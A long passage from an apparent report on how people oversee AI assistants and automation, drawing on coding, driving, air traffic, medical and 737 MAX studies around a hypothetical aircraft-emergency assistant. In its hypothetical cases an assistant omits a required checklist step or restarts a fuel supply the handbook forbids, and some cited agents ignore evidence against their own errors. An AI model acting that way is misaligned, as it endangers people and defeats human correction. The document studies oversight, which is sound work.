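| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

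Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.

The largest drop was between the number of people who checked something and the number who checked something relevant. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't have. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should have been zero.

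Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" is a similarly general check. "Where should the cabin heat be when I've finished?" is a much better question, but a pilot who has forgotten the cabin heat won't think to ask it.

In five tasks, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. AI agents seem to have a similar weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of these, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and usually no agent acted on it. In AeroCopilotBench's electrical-fire runs, a model saw that the fire warning was still on but dismissed it as left over from a fire that was out. A pilot can't assume that the assistant will notice a contradiction just because it has the information.

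Knowledge of programming helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using the assistant every day may not make pilots good at checking it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart activity weren't reliable signs of good oversight. If careful checking mostly looks like sitting still, an examiner watching from the back of a cockpit will have trouble telling it from inattention.

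A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is a hint at most. It is still worrying, because an assistant might give correct answers for months before an emergency occurs.

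It's hard to say whether pilots would do better or worse. One participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. A pilot has stronger reasons to check, but fewer ways of checking and much less time during the fire.

### Separating checking ability from suspicion

Participants in the coding study fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. One said the results had made them suspect a trap. Suspicion could have made people look harder, but they still had to fix the code. If they had only had to accept or reject the agent's work, they could have scored better on defective code by rejecting more work indiscriminately.

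Researchers can separate ability from suspicion with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who oversee AI. The test has to include sound responses as well as faulty ones. Suppose a pilot reviews 40 of the assistant's emergency responses, half of which contain a planted fault, and flags those that seem wrong:

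| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty responses | 12 hits | 8 misses |
| 20 sound responses | 4 false alarms | 16 correct acceptances |

The hit rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60, and the false-alarm rate is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.20. A pilot who flagged everything would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1.00, so the flags would be worthless.

The theory assumes that each response gives the pilot a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Faulty responses give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d-prime (d′) is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations:

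d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, where 0.50 becomes zero. For this pilot, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ = 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.1. A d′ of zero would mean that the pilot couldn't tell faulty responses from sound ones.

The pilot also has to decide how strong the impression must be before flagging a response. This threshold is called the criterion:

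c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For this pilot, c is about 0.29. A positive value means a tendency to accept, and a negative one a tendency to flag.

A more suspicious pilot might flag 16 of the 20 faulty responses and eight of the 20 sound ones. This pilot catches four more faults than the first but is no better at telling faulty responses from sound ones. D-prime is again about 1.10, and only the criterion has changed, to −0.29. Both pilots judged 28 of the 40 responses correctly. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out, accuracy can change because a reviewer sees the difference better or because the reviewer has become more suspicious, and these call for different remedies. A pilot with a low d-prime needs to learn the procedure or have the handbook available. A pilot who can see the faults but hesitates to flag them may need a lower threshold, and might adopt one if flagging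 a response didn't require filling in a form.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI recommendation can also change how much evidence people consider sufficient, and so which errors they make, even when their overall performance stays the same. A pilot who would normally want two signs of an engine fire might settle for one because the assistant has already displayed "engine fire" on the tablet.

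A single d-prime for all faults can be misleading. If ten of the planted faults were wrong values and ten were omissions, the first pilot's 12 hits might be all ten wrong values and only two omissions. The overall hit rate of 0.60 would hide how poorly this pilot detects omissions. Examiners should therefore report results for the two types of fault separately and plant more than ten of each, because with only ten, two lucky guesses could raise the hit rate by 0.20.

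A test that shows the pilot only the assistant's list can't produce a useful score for predicting whether the assistant will follow it. If the assistant displays the same correct list whether or not it will skip a step during the fire, the pilot has no basis for flagging one case more often than the other. In the long run, the hit rate and false-alarm rate will be equal, and d-prime will be zero however much the pilot knows.

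Results may also change with the quality of the AI system. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a patient-monitoring study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases, with and without AI predictions and annotations. The researchers linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that the researchers recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. A pilot who has reviewed only an assistant's obvious mistakes may do much worse with more plausible ones.

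### When faults are rare

Half the responses in the pilot's test were faulty, which makes measurement easier but is far more than would be acceptable in an aeroplane. Suppose that only 20 of every 1,000 responses are faulty in normal use, and that the pilot's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The pilot will then catch 0.60 × 20 = 12 faulty responses, miss eight, and wrongly flag 0.20 × 980 = 196 sound ones.

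Only 12 of the 208 flags are correct, or about one in 17. The pilot is as able as before but has far more sound responses to flag by mistake.

The pilot's acceptance is also weaker evidence that a response is sound than it seems. Of the 792 responses the pilot accepts, eight are faulty, or about 1%, compared with 2% of all responses before the check. The check therefore halves the risk. That is useful, but a manager who saw "approved by a qualified pilot" beside a response might expect a much larger reduction.

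The more suspicious pilot would catch 16 of the 20 faults, but would also flag 392 sound responses. A pilot who finds that nearly all their flags are mistaken may start to flag fewer responses, which would reduce both false alarms and hits. The hit rate could then be lower in everyday use than in the test.

On the ground, a false alarm does little harm. The pilot can look up all 208 flagged responses in the handbook, at perhaps a minute each, and find 12 faults that might otherwise have gone undetected before a flight. During a fire, the pilot may have no time to look anything up, and acting on a flag means overriding the assistant. A pilot who did so every time would block 196 sound responses to stop 12 faulty ones.

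## Noticing a wrong response and stopping it in time

A pilot on the ground has hours to correct a fault in the assistant's list, but during a fire even a competent pilot may not have time to correct it before it does harm. Most research on such interventions involves ordinary automation in cars, aircraft and simulated control rooms. Few of the studies involve an AI system, and even fewer involve an emergency response.

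### The time budget

To intervene, an operator has to notice that something has happened, diagnose what is wrong, decide what to do, and act. The action step continues until the correction takes effect, so it includes any delay in the machine.

Suppose the flames have gone out and the assistant, which can work the controls in this version, turns the fuel back on to restart the engine. Cessna forbids a restart after an engine fire. In this example, fuel reaches the hot engine 12 seconds after the selector moves. That figure and the times in the table are invented.

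| Part | What the pilot does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees that the fuel selector has moved | 4 seconds |
| Diagnosing | Realises that the assistant is trying to restart the engine | 6 seconds |
| Deciding | Chooses to overrule it | 3 seconds |
| Acting | Turns the fuel off again | 2 seconds |
| Total | | 15 seconds |

The pilot makes no mistake but takes 15 seconds, three more than the 12 available. Acting faster wouldn't solve the problem, because the pilot would need 13 seconds even if acting took no time. Halving the diagnosis time would bring the total to exactly 12 seconds, which leaves no margin.

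The pilot could save more time by turning the selector back before working out why it moved. Noticing the movement and reversing it takes only six seconds. Reversing it is safe after an engine fire, when the pilot is going to land without power anyway. But if the engine had stopped without a fire, the same reflex could block a restart that would have saved the flight. A quick response like this therefore has to do little harm when the system was right.

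In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah apply a similar time budget to aircraft and automated cars. They compare the time from the trigger to the hazardous event with the time the operator and machine need to prevent it, and point out that both vary. An average can therefore be misleading. If ten pilots take 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11, 14 and 17 seconds to turn the fuel off, their average of 11 seconds is within the limit, but two of them are too late.

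Sherry and Bashatah propose accepting a design only if fewer than 0.1% of interventions come too late. They would estimate this share by computer simulation. Showing that a failure is that rare with real pilots would take thousands of trials. The estimate would depend on how well the simulation represents what pilots notice.

In some cases the operator never had enough time. Sherry and Bashatah analysed ten rear-end crashes involving automated vehicles and found that in seven of them the driver would have had to brake harder than 0.7 g to avoid the crash, which they treat as infeasible. Harder braking could have prevented the other three crashes, so better training might have helped only those three drivers. The sample is small, and 13 of the 48 crashes in the wider analysis had no usable data, in some cases because the driver never intervened.

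### Measuring an intervention

In a simulator, researchers can start timing when a planted fault begins and record every movement of the controls. An eye tracker can show when the operator first looks at the relevant display. Diagnosing the fault and deciding how to respond are harder to time because researchers can't observe either one directly. They can usually measure only the time between the first look and the first action, unless the operator thinks aloud, which could change the timing.

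Researchers also have to choose when to stop timing a response. In driving studies, they often stop when the driver's hands return to the wheel. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which a distracting task didn't delay this movement but did make the takeover worse. Experienced drivers also tended to take over about as quickly as novices, but with better results. Taking the controls quickly is therefore weak evidence that the operator has understood the situation.

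Schnebelen and colleagues instead judged a takeover by its outcome, counting it as a success if the driver hit nothing. Their 118 participants read a text in a simulator while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, and an alert told the driver to take over. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the alert. In the earlier study that supplied the scenario, 59% of participants had collided with another vehicle. Eight seconds is plenty of time to take hold of the steering wheel, but probably not always enough to find out what is around the car and choose a way past the stationary vehicle.

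Those drivers also had an alert when they were needed. A system that doesn't detect its own error gives no alert, so the operator has to notice the error unaided. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a closer test of this, in which a simulated car drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend. The researchers based the drift on recordings of how two commercial systems behaved on a real country road. In another scenario, the car braked unnecessarily. An equivalent test for the pilot would have the assistant turn the fuel back on without displaying anything.

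Operators who never respond have no intervention time, so the average can leave them out. If two more pilots joined the ten above and neither touched the fuel selector, the average would still be 11 seconds, but four of the 12 would have failed. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five participants because of technical problems or improper takeovers, which included not responding at all. That may be reasonable in a study of which mental abilities predict success, but an examiner who wants to know how often takeovers fail should count a missing response as a failure.

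### Automation bias

Mosier and Skitka define automation bias as using automation "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing" (quoted in Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). People with this bias use the machine as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence. A pilot who follows a false fire warning without looking at the instruments shows automation bias, but one who looks and finds that every available instrument agrees with the warning has just had bad luck.

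The bias can affect the noticing part of the time budget, because an operator who relies on the system to announce problems may not look for others. It can also affect diagnosis, because the operator may accept the system's explanation without testing it, which is faster than making a diagnosis. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message may have acted promptly, so a short response time isn't by itself evidence of good supervision.

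An operator can search for evidence and still give too much weight to the system's answer. Schlicker and colleagues describe how a recommendation can act as an anchor, so that people look mainly for findings that fit it. In that case, telling operators to check more would probably help little, because they already believe they are checking.

People may also follow a machine in an apparent emergency just after seeing it perform badly. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide participants through a building, then staged a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide them poorly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people didn't leave by the way they had come in.

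The staged fire is one of the few experiments that put people in something like an emergency, but the robot was guiding the participants, and they had no duty to supervise it. They may also have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let them come to harm, or that a robot in a smoky corridor was there to guide people out. A pilot with a handbook and a licence has more reason to object. Even so, the result suggests that one visible failure is not enough to make people cautious.

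### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse. The 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60% in the second ten, 50% in the third and zero in the last. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

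The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Half the recordings in each set were normal, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and the number rose to 18 after a direct question about changes in the system.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Designers call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case before the machine can influence them. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people override wrong recommendations.

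Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last set, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unassisted judgments that participants made by ear were not significantly worse in the later sets than in the first. But their accuracy fell below that unassisted level after they saw the AI's recommendation, so they must have changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

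One possible explanation is that participants who judged first noticed they were disagreeing with the AI more often and concluded that they were the ones who were wrong. Their ratings show that they became less confident in their own initial answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were about as good as before. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The claim of 96% accuracy may have encouraged this self-doubt. Schlicker and colleagues call the explanation tentative, and the study didn't test it directly.

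Oversight could be called successful if a person and an AI system together do better than the AI alone, or if they do at least as well as the person alone. The physicians missed the first standard when they scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time. With a system that was always wrong, they scored 58%, which met the first standard but missed the second, because physicians working without the system did better. They prevented some harm, but a hospital could not have relied on them to restore normal accuracy.

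Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and no patient was deteriorating while they listened. The study therefore measured whether they noticed and overrode wrong answers, but not whether they could have done so in time in an emergency. Time pressure would probably make both noticing and overriding harder.

Some features of the experiment may also have made the physicians look worse than they would on a ward. They had only the sound, its picture and a few details about the patient, with no vital signs, and they couldn't examine anyone. Eighteen of them were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. The sets always came in the same order, so the researchers can't rule out effects such as tiredness, nor can they separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong recommendations. On the other hand, the AI's accuracy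 fell unusually steeply. A real system's decline from 95% to 85% over several months would be much harder to notice.

### Why more automation can make a takeover slower

Operators of more automated systems have less to do, but they may also know less about the current situation when the system fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch and colleagues found it in several kinds of work. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the meta-analysis, people with more automation had less work and did better in routine operation, but were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to take over.

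Griffiths and colleagues tested the takeover part with 204 students, who had to keep aircraft from coming too close to one another in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. The student judged whether each pair would come too close and, if so, moved one of them. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions failed without warning on the same six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve unaided.

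Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, though there was no significant difference in how many they resolved. The response times exclude conflicts that students never resolved. The delay may not have mattered much in this task, but in the fuel example it would use up the pilot's entire 12 seconds.

It's less clear why the students were slower. Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness, so they couldn't test the usual explanation, which is that people who don't have to examine each pair of aircraft lose track of where the aircraft are heading. The results don't support another explanation very well, that people with too little to do stop paying attention, because students resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload was higher than usual for them. Students also did better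 when they trusted the automation more than usual, whereas in an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust had slowed people down. An employer therefore shouldn't treat an operator's stated trust as a reliable warning sign.

The same difference could arise with the pilot's assistant. A pilot who moves each control when prompted knows that the fuel is off, but has to look at the selector to check if the assistant moves the controls itself. But a prompting assistant also takes up more of the pilot's time during the fire, and the pilot might carry out the steps more slowly than the assistant would. More automation can still be safer overall if it fails rarely enough. The students had little experience and the automation failed on a fifth of the conflicts, so the experiment can't show whether more automation would be safer with trained operators and more reliable systems.

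### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Operators may intervene late even when they are looking. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018) tested drivers on a track in a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal either a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds before reaching it.

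The test car braked by itself in one of the three experiments. In the other two, which had 76 drivers, the driver had to steer or brake. All 76 had received detailed instructions that they were responsible for supervising the car and intervening when necessary. Some had also attended a class on the system's limitations about a week earlier. The car reminded drivers to watch the road if they looked away too much, and some also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

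The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Victor and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in expectations. The car had handled everything for half an hour, and the drivers saw the obstacle but didn't understand in time that they had to act.

These drivers were looking, but they recognised too late, or not at all, that the car wouldn't respond. Three seconds is not long enough to wait and see whether the automation will brake and then brake manually. An eye tracker would have recorded the drivers as attentive, and a written test would probably have shown that they knew their responsibilities.

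There are reasons to be careful with the exact percentage. Any contact with the obstacle counted as a crash, and the figure combines crashes into the car with crashes into the rubbish bag, which a driver might reasonably prefer to hit rather than swerve. All the drivers worked for Volvo, though not on automated driving, and some may have trusted the company's car more than the public would. They were also on a test track with experimenters on board, so they may not have expected danger. A driver who expects the researchers to prevent a crash has less reason to intervene, although a pilot might also fail to intervene because they expect the assistant to handle a fire.

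A later simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar delay using a different method. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Drivers using such a system made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when they drove manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers started to respond before the hazard had fully developed. A supervisor who waits for clear evidence that the automation has failed loses that extra time to respond.

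### Intervening too early

An unnecessary intervention can also do harm, so acting sooner is not always better. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck or went the wrong way. Participants could intervene once, by marking a point on the map for the robot to go to. The researchers then continued the simulation and measured how much more or less of the tunnel the robot explored than it did without help.

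The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, reacting to obvious signs such as the robot stopping near a wall. The 11 intermediate and five experienced participants gave the robot more time to recover by itself. When the experienced operators intervened, they usually directed the robot away from the trouble, while some of the others sent it back into a narrow tunnel. The robot explored more after help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference to how much it explored.

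In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than after human intervention. Its only serious mistake there came late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake.

Novices were also about as confident as the experienced operators, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 on average compared with 6.8, while intermediate participants averaged 4.2. Eight people's ratings are missing, but the pattern is another reason not to choose supervisors by how confident they feel.

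The study provides only limited evidence about expertise. It included five experienced operators, and its statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The experienced operators also knew this particular robot, so their patience may reflect knowledge of what it could recover from more than general skill at supervision.

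Their patience would also be less useful in an emergency. A robot that has stopped in a tunnel loses a little time while the operator waits, and it may free itself. If the assistant turns the fuel back on after an engine fire, a pilot who waits uses up the 12 seconds, and nothing suggests that the assistant will correct itself. People who know how a system normally fails can tell which failures it will recover from, and this might also be true of the pilot. But the pilot could learn how the assistant fails only by seeing it handle many simulated emergencies.

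### What Boeing assumed about pilots of the 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when designers rely on a time budget they haven't tested under realistic conditions. The automation was conventional software, not AI. The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in both investigations. Its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing had assumed about pilots with what the crews did. The report relies on the preliminary accident reports, so it isn't a final account of the causes.

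The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, a function that moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did so when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

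Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement, act immediately to relieve the force on their controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It also assumed they could do this without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the classification determined which safety requirements the system had to meet.

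Sherry and Bashatah give figures for the prompt response that such guidance assumes. In flight tests of control malfunctions, they report, the FAA has test pilots delay their response to represent an ordinary crew, allowing one second for detection and three for reaction. They trace the three-second figure to a 1968 document, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight isn't expecting a malfunction.

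Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating what caused the movement. The pilots felt the force on the control column, saw the trim wheel turn and saw the nose drop. In the accidents, a faulty sensor reading triggered both MCAS and several warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts reported that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about airspeed and altitude. Boeing's tests included none of these warnings, so they measured only how pilots diagnosed the stabilizer problem on its own.

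Three crews faced the full set of warnings. The first was flying a Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its accident. After countering several nose-down movements, the captain disconnected the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he switched the trim back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again for the rest of the flight. The crew also worked through three checklists. They landed safely, so the fault was survivable, but they hadn't recognised it as quickly as Boeing had assumed.

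On 29 October 2018, another crew took off in the same aircraft. Over about six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots noticed and countered each movement with the trim switches, but they did not disconnect the system that caused it. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Some of the pilots in Au's experiment had also used the trim switches against a runaway stabilizer, and one had seen this work in flight, but the switches stopped MCAS for only five seconds at a time.

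The Ethiopian Airlines crew on 10 March 2019 got further in diagnosing the problem. The captain began to counter the first nose-down movement about three seconds after it ended, but reversed only part of it. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and he countered that too. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But the stabilizer was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

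This crew had noticed the movement, found a correct response and carried it out, but the aircraft was still not under control. If the time budget ended when the operator flipped the right switch, this would have counted as a success. The budget has to run until the danger is over and account for the time and strength needed to undo what the automation has already done.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what these crews actually faced. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who rely on an immediate and correct response from pilots consider every alert that could accompany the failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for testing such assumptions.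 A comparable test for the Cessna pilot would include the assistant's fault in a simulated flight that also has smoke, dead instruments and a field to reach.

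## How the design of oversight changes the ability to check

The same pilot could catch the missing cabin-heat step in one cockpit and overlook it in another, depending largely on what they can see, when they have to judge the assistant's response, who has the final say if the two disagree, and how the pilot trains and works. Designers and employers have some control over all of these. However, several sensible changes have helped less than their designers hoped, and one made people more confident when they were wrong.

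### What the operator sees

A single fault in a chemical plant can set off dozens of alarms in the control room. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, compared ways of supporting operators in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants, mostly engineering students, each handled three faults, such as the loss of automatic pressure control in the methanol tank. The plant had 80 alarms, and the researchers divided the participants equally among four set-ups:

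| Group | Alarms | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen, with an AI system that suggested actions |

After each fault, participants rated the support they had received from 1 to 5. Group 1, which had no priorities on its display, gave average ratings of 2.2 to 2.8 for help in telling urgent alarms from minor ones, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 in the other groups. Participants with the AI system gave their procedures no higher ratings for helpfulness than participants who had the same procedures on screen without it. For the second fault, their average rating was 3.98, significantly lower than the 4.57 given by group 2, which used paper procedures.

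These ratings show how well supported people felt, but someone can feel well supported while missing a fault, so the researchers' observations are more useful here. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people using the AI system accidentally skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem. Several didn't immediately notice its suggestions. People who tried to follow both the AI system and the on-screen procedure sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI.

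A second source of information therefore doesn't always make checking easier. The operator has to match it against the first while alarms are sounding, and may mistake a difference in wording for a real disagreement. The study doesn't report how many people made each error. The AI's suggestions also contained no planted faults, so the experiment can't show how often participants would have caught one.

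A confusing display can also spoil an intervention. One participant tried to press the blue button that closed a window on the screen, but instead pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was also blue.

Designers can also make an alert more specific, so that it tells the operator what kind of action to prepare for. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tested this with 45 people who watched videos of a car driving itself. A cue told them to prepare for a lane change, a speed change, or either one. They then pressed one of two buttons to respond. Specific cues made their responses about 40 milliseconds faster on average, and errors stayed at around 1% with both kinds of cue.

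In half the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, an interruption that stood in for a distraction such as a phone call. Specific cues saved 50 milliseconds without the interruption and 37 with it, so Berger and colleagues recommend muting calls during a takeover.

Forty milliseconds is only about 0.3% of the 12 seconds before fuel reaches the pilot's hot engine. A specific cue might save more time for a pilot who isn't expecting trouble, but the experiment didn't test this, because participants knew that every trial would require a response. The specific cues were also always right. If a cue named the wrong control, responding to it faster would make matters worse.

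### Making the missing step visible

The tablet in the engine-fire example shows one prompt at a time, so a missing prompt leaves no trace. A better display would keep the handbook's six steps on the screen and put the assistant's prompts beside them:

| Handbook step | Assistant's prompt | Pilot's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture to idle cut-off | Same | Done |
| Fuel selector off | Same | Done |
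| Master switch off | Same | Done |
| Cabin heat and air off, except the overhead vents | **None** | **Not done** |
| Glide at 100 knots, or faster if the fire continues | **85 knots** | **Not done** |
| Forced landing | Same | Not done |

The pilot no longer has to remember the cabin-heat step, but does have to notice if the assistant hasn't prompted it. The left-hand column must come from a stored copy of the handbook, because if the assistant wrote it, the same step could be missing from both columns. The pilot confirms each step by hand because the tablet may be unable to sense the cabin-heat knob's position.

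If an emergency has a clear checklist and the tablet already shows the handbook's steps, the pilot may not need the assistant's list. An assistant would be more useful for diagnosing the problem or adapting the response to unusual circumstances, but then the tablet would have no complete answer to show beside the assistant's advice. The display also can't protect a pilot who is following the checklist for a different emergency.

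Researchers have tested a similar idea on an AI agent that does tasks in a web browser, with mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people in each (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In the first, participants had the agent's usual display, a long record of its steps with summaries. They and the agent often reached a wrong result. Ten of 12 attempts failed on a task to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

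For the third study, the researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The six-row table could falsely reassure a pilot in the same way. If the tablet had loaded the handbook for a different aircraft, the assistant's steps might match that handbook and still be wrong for the one being flown. The studies were small and did not involve emergencies, but they are a good reason to test a new display with planted faults instead of asking pilots whether they like it.

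### When the operator judges

An operator who receives a ready-made recommendation has to work backwards from the answer and look for reasons to accept or reject it. Designers can instead provide information earlier, so that the operator can work forwards to a decision. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared these approaches with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose an alternative airport after an engine failure, after a passenger's heart attack, and after their destination closed. Eight pilots used each version of a tablet system:

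- **Recommendations:** Once something had gone wrong, the system ranked the nearby airports and recommended up to three.
- **Continuous support:** From normal flight onwards, the system highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, but never recommended one.
- **Both:** The system gave highlights during normal flight and recommendations after something went wrong.
- **No AI:** The pilots had a plain table of the same airports, and only after something had gone wrong.

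The system scored airports with a hand-tuned formula, not machine learning, but the formula was complicated enough that pilots couldn't easily tell why one airport scored higher than another.

The closed destination was the best test of checking. Hamburg had lost power, and the system recommended Hanover, which is nearby and has good connections for the passengers. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up, and the system took no account of traffic. The important consideration was missing from the screen, much like the cabin heat. The researchers counted the pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

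| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |

Only the recommendations group did significantly worse than the group without AI (p = 0.02). *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later summary of this research, states that continuous support led to less overreliance than recommendations. The numbers don't establish that, because even if the two versions were equally misleading, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 30% of the time.

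Continuous support may also have misled pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots who judged the runways usable still found the red hard to ignore. Pilots without AI saw the same runway information in plain type and mostly disregarded it.

The pilots' reasoning supports the researchers' idea a little better, though the evidence comes from very few pilots. In the recommendations group, only two thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and considered the options for themselves, as the researchers had predicted.

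Working forwards didn't slow the pilots down. After the engine failure, those with continuous support decided an average of 99 seconds sooner than those without AI. After the heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca as the place to go if something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots who had only the recommendation had to check it first.

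Early preparation can go out of date, however. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine before they chose an airport, and by then the aircraft had flown further. The preparation also didn't suit the situation when Hamburg closed, because most pilots had planned for a quick landing and now had plenty of time.

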